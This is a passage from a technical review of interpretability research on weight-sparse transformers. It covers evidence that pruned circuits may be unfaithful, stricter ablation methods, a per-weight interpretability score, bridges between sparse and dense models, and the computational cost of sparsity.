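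*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Drori measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges, and set ablated nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The original finding therefore mostly holds under a measure that doesn't favour sparse networks by construction.

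But Drori also gives four reasons to doubt that pruned circuits show what the full model does.

Drori tested pruning on a nonsense task. Given "when rita went to the woods," the model should continue with "she", but Drori pruned it to predict "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The resulting circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real task. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needs a larger circuit. Still, 30 nodes is very few, and a researcher who saw only the circuit and its loss could easily believe that the model had learned this rule.

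A commenter on the post suggested how this can happen. Suppose one node raises the logit of "when" by 4 after women's names, and another lowers it by 4. The two cancel in the full model, so it never predicts "when" there. If pruning keeps the first node and ablates the second, the remaining circuit does predict "when". A large network has many such combinations, and pruning searches for the ones that lower the loss.

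In the ordinary pronoun task, the full model uses a head that attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit includes that head but none of its query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes are active on names and almost nowhere else. But it leaves out how the full model finds the name, which is a large part of what an explanation should cover.

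Some nodes change roles after pruning. One is positive on men's names in the full model but negative on women's names in the pruned one. Another distinguishes questions from statements only after pruning, so a description based on its activity in the pruned model would be wrong for the full model.

Drori's fourth test used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him". In every prompt used for pruning, the two people were of opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right on 81% of prompts where both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits almost always gave the wrong pronoun on those same-gender prompts.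 Better pruning prompts would have ruled out the wrong circuits, but researchers won't always know which rules their prompts fail to separate.

Normalisation can also inflate a pruned circuit's apparent performance. Before the output, the model rescales its final vector to a standard size. Suppose the full vector has a length of 10, with 2 units pointing towards the right answer, and pruning leaves a vector of length 1 with 0.5 units in that direction. After rescaling, the part pointing towards the right answer is 0.5 of the vector's length instead of 0.2, although the circuit supplied only a quarter of the original contribution. When Drori held the rescaling factors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model and worse in another.

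Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and that the results provide little evidence about weight-sparse training itself. They also don't directly refute OpenAI's circuits, because Drori used zero ablation. With mean ablation, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes, and Drori thinks those larger circuits may have been more faithful. A commenter was surprised by the size difference, because their team had generally found larger circuits with zero ablation, but called the evidence about changed roles "very crisp".

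The nonsense task weakens Gao and colleagues' argument that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. They reasoned that abnormal activations should hurt performance far more often than they help. That may be true in general, but pruning selects the rare combinations that help. The best support for the bracket circuit is therefore its predictions about the full model.

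### Stricter ways to remove the rest

The commenter who explained the cancelling nodes also proposed a remedy. After a researcher chooses which nodes to keep, an adversary chooses which of the others to ablate to make the loss as high as possible. In the example above, the adversary would leave the second node in place and the nonsense circuit would fail. The adversary must make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could make even a faithful circuit fail by exploiting noise in single inputs.

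*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) replaces each node's activation with the one from a slightly altered prompt that has a different right answer, rather than with an average or zero. Gao and colleagues had found that replacements of this kind missed parts of a circuit. In the task about sets and strings, the two prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them leaves the name unchanged and the test can't detect the nodes that carry it.

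A third option is to use the full model's decisions as the circuit's target, instead of the correct answers to the task. The nonsense circuit would fail to meet this target. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) takes this approach to circuits in an image classifier, and also stops normalisation from enlarging a pruned vector. It compares each circuit with random ones that have the same number of active nodes at each location.

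Under the strictest standard, causal scrubbing, one should be able to replace any node outside the circuit with any value it takes on ordinary text. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet this standard, and they found in early tests that it was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruning by removing a single weight from an otherwise intact network. Without choosing a task first, they look for where that weight matters across the whole range of text the model was built for.

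For each sampled MLP weight, they set it to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model sees those places and writes 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". To test a rule $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule holds. If $\text{CE}_0$ is the normal loss, $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $\text{CE}_f$ the loss with the weight present only where $f$ holds, then

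$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0} .$$

Recovery is the fraction of lost performance regained by restoring the weight only on tokens where the rule holds, and the inverse is the fraction regained by restoring it only on the other tokens. The score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse. For example, if recovery is 90% and the inverse is 20%, the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if it scores at least 0.75 and the rule holds on at most half of all tokens.

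They applied this to a sparse model from OpenAI, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70M, which is dense. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

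The right-hand column is the most trustworthy and shows the clearest difference between sparse and dense models. The abstract's range of 12–31% doesn't match any column. The paper also reports that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but this count includes the weights fixed at zero, about 98–99% of the total.

The order of the four models stayed the same with other thresholds, other numbers of candidate rules and three other language models as the explainer. The rates changed by up to 30 percentage points with the choice of explainer, so they are more useful for comparing how easy networks are to explain than for measuring how much of a network anyone understands. A random rule that holds on a share $p$ of tokens would score about $p$, which is at most 0.5, so it can't reach 0.75.

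The score hardly penalises rules that are too broad. If a weight matters only after `import`, a rule that covers all of those tokens and 40% of all others still scores close to 1, because restoring the weight on the other tokens has no effect. Descriptions of latents also suffer from this poor precision. The comparison with dense models is more robust because their rules could be just as broad.

Effect size may also explain part of the difference. Removing one weight from a dense network usually changes the loss too little to distinguish from noise, and the Pythia sample contained no weights with a large effect. A low score for a dense network may therefore mean that a single weight is too small a unit, not that the network's computation is harder to explain. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed reliably.

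Most of the rules concern one token or its neighbours, but the rules for some weights need more context. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule based on the current token scored −0.98, because a quote mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. A rule with access to the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that a weight whose role depends on meaning or longer context would fail their test even if it had a simple explanation. They also stress that knowing when a weight matters doesn't mean knowing what it computes.

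### Bridges to dense models

Researchers can use a sparse model to explain an existing dense model only if they can connect the two. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge between them before every attention block and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back.

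Training penalizes errors in converting states between the dense and sparse models, in either direction. It also runs hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and penalizes differences between their predictions and the dense model's. For example, if the dense model is in state $h^d_i$ before block $i$, the encoder $f_i$ converts it to $f_i(h^d_i)$ and the sparse model computes the rest. A network with $L$ blocks has $2^L$ possible hybrids, so training uses only those that switch once.

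They tested the bridges with two edits, both in four-layer models. In the first, they changed a channel of the sparse model that represents the type of quote from double to single. The bridge converted that change into an edit of the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. The second edit changed a channel that distinguishes lines starting with words like "while" from other lines. It made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

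These edits show that researchers can use a readable channel in one network to find a useful direction in another. The dense model may still not have the same circuit, because a mixture of features can also steer a model. To establish that the circuits match, researchers would need to show that each step in the sparse circuit predicts a corresponding effect in the dense model. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

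Another way to use sparsity on an existing model is to retrain it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for attention, and found that the new circuits in GPT-2 overlapped with the original ones by about 40–50%. The paper treats the difference as an expected result of reorganising the computation. That is reasonable if people will use the new model, but the difference makes the sparse circuits a poor guide to the old one.

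*Circuit Condensation* (2026) tries to limit such drift. Its method alternates between removing connections and training a small add-on to restore the original model's output probabilities. Training on the correct answers instead could let the add-on relearn the task through whatever connections remained. Matching the original outputs prevents some of this relearning, though two different computations can still give the same probabilities.

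### What sparsity costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this is because graphics processors multiply large, regular blocks of numbers quickly, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits built for dense blocks are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built hardware couldn't close the gap, because routing each weight separately takes extra space on the chip.

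*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Its 2026 conference abstract still gives that limit, as do Barez and colleagues. Some later work uses weight-sparse models as small test beds. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), for example, trains them partly because their circuits are small enough to extract and compare repeatedly.

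The team's main aim, according to the forum version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. The team doesn't expect to train the most capable models this way. If sparse and dense models share common circuit patterns, studying the moderate-sized model would give researchers ideas about what to look for in larger ones. A less demanding plan is to train a bridged sparse model only on text about one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would explain much less of the dense model, and researchers would still have to check that the sparse model's circuits match the dense model's own.
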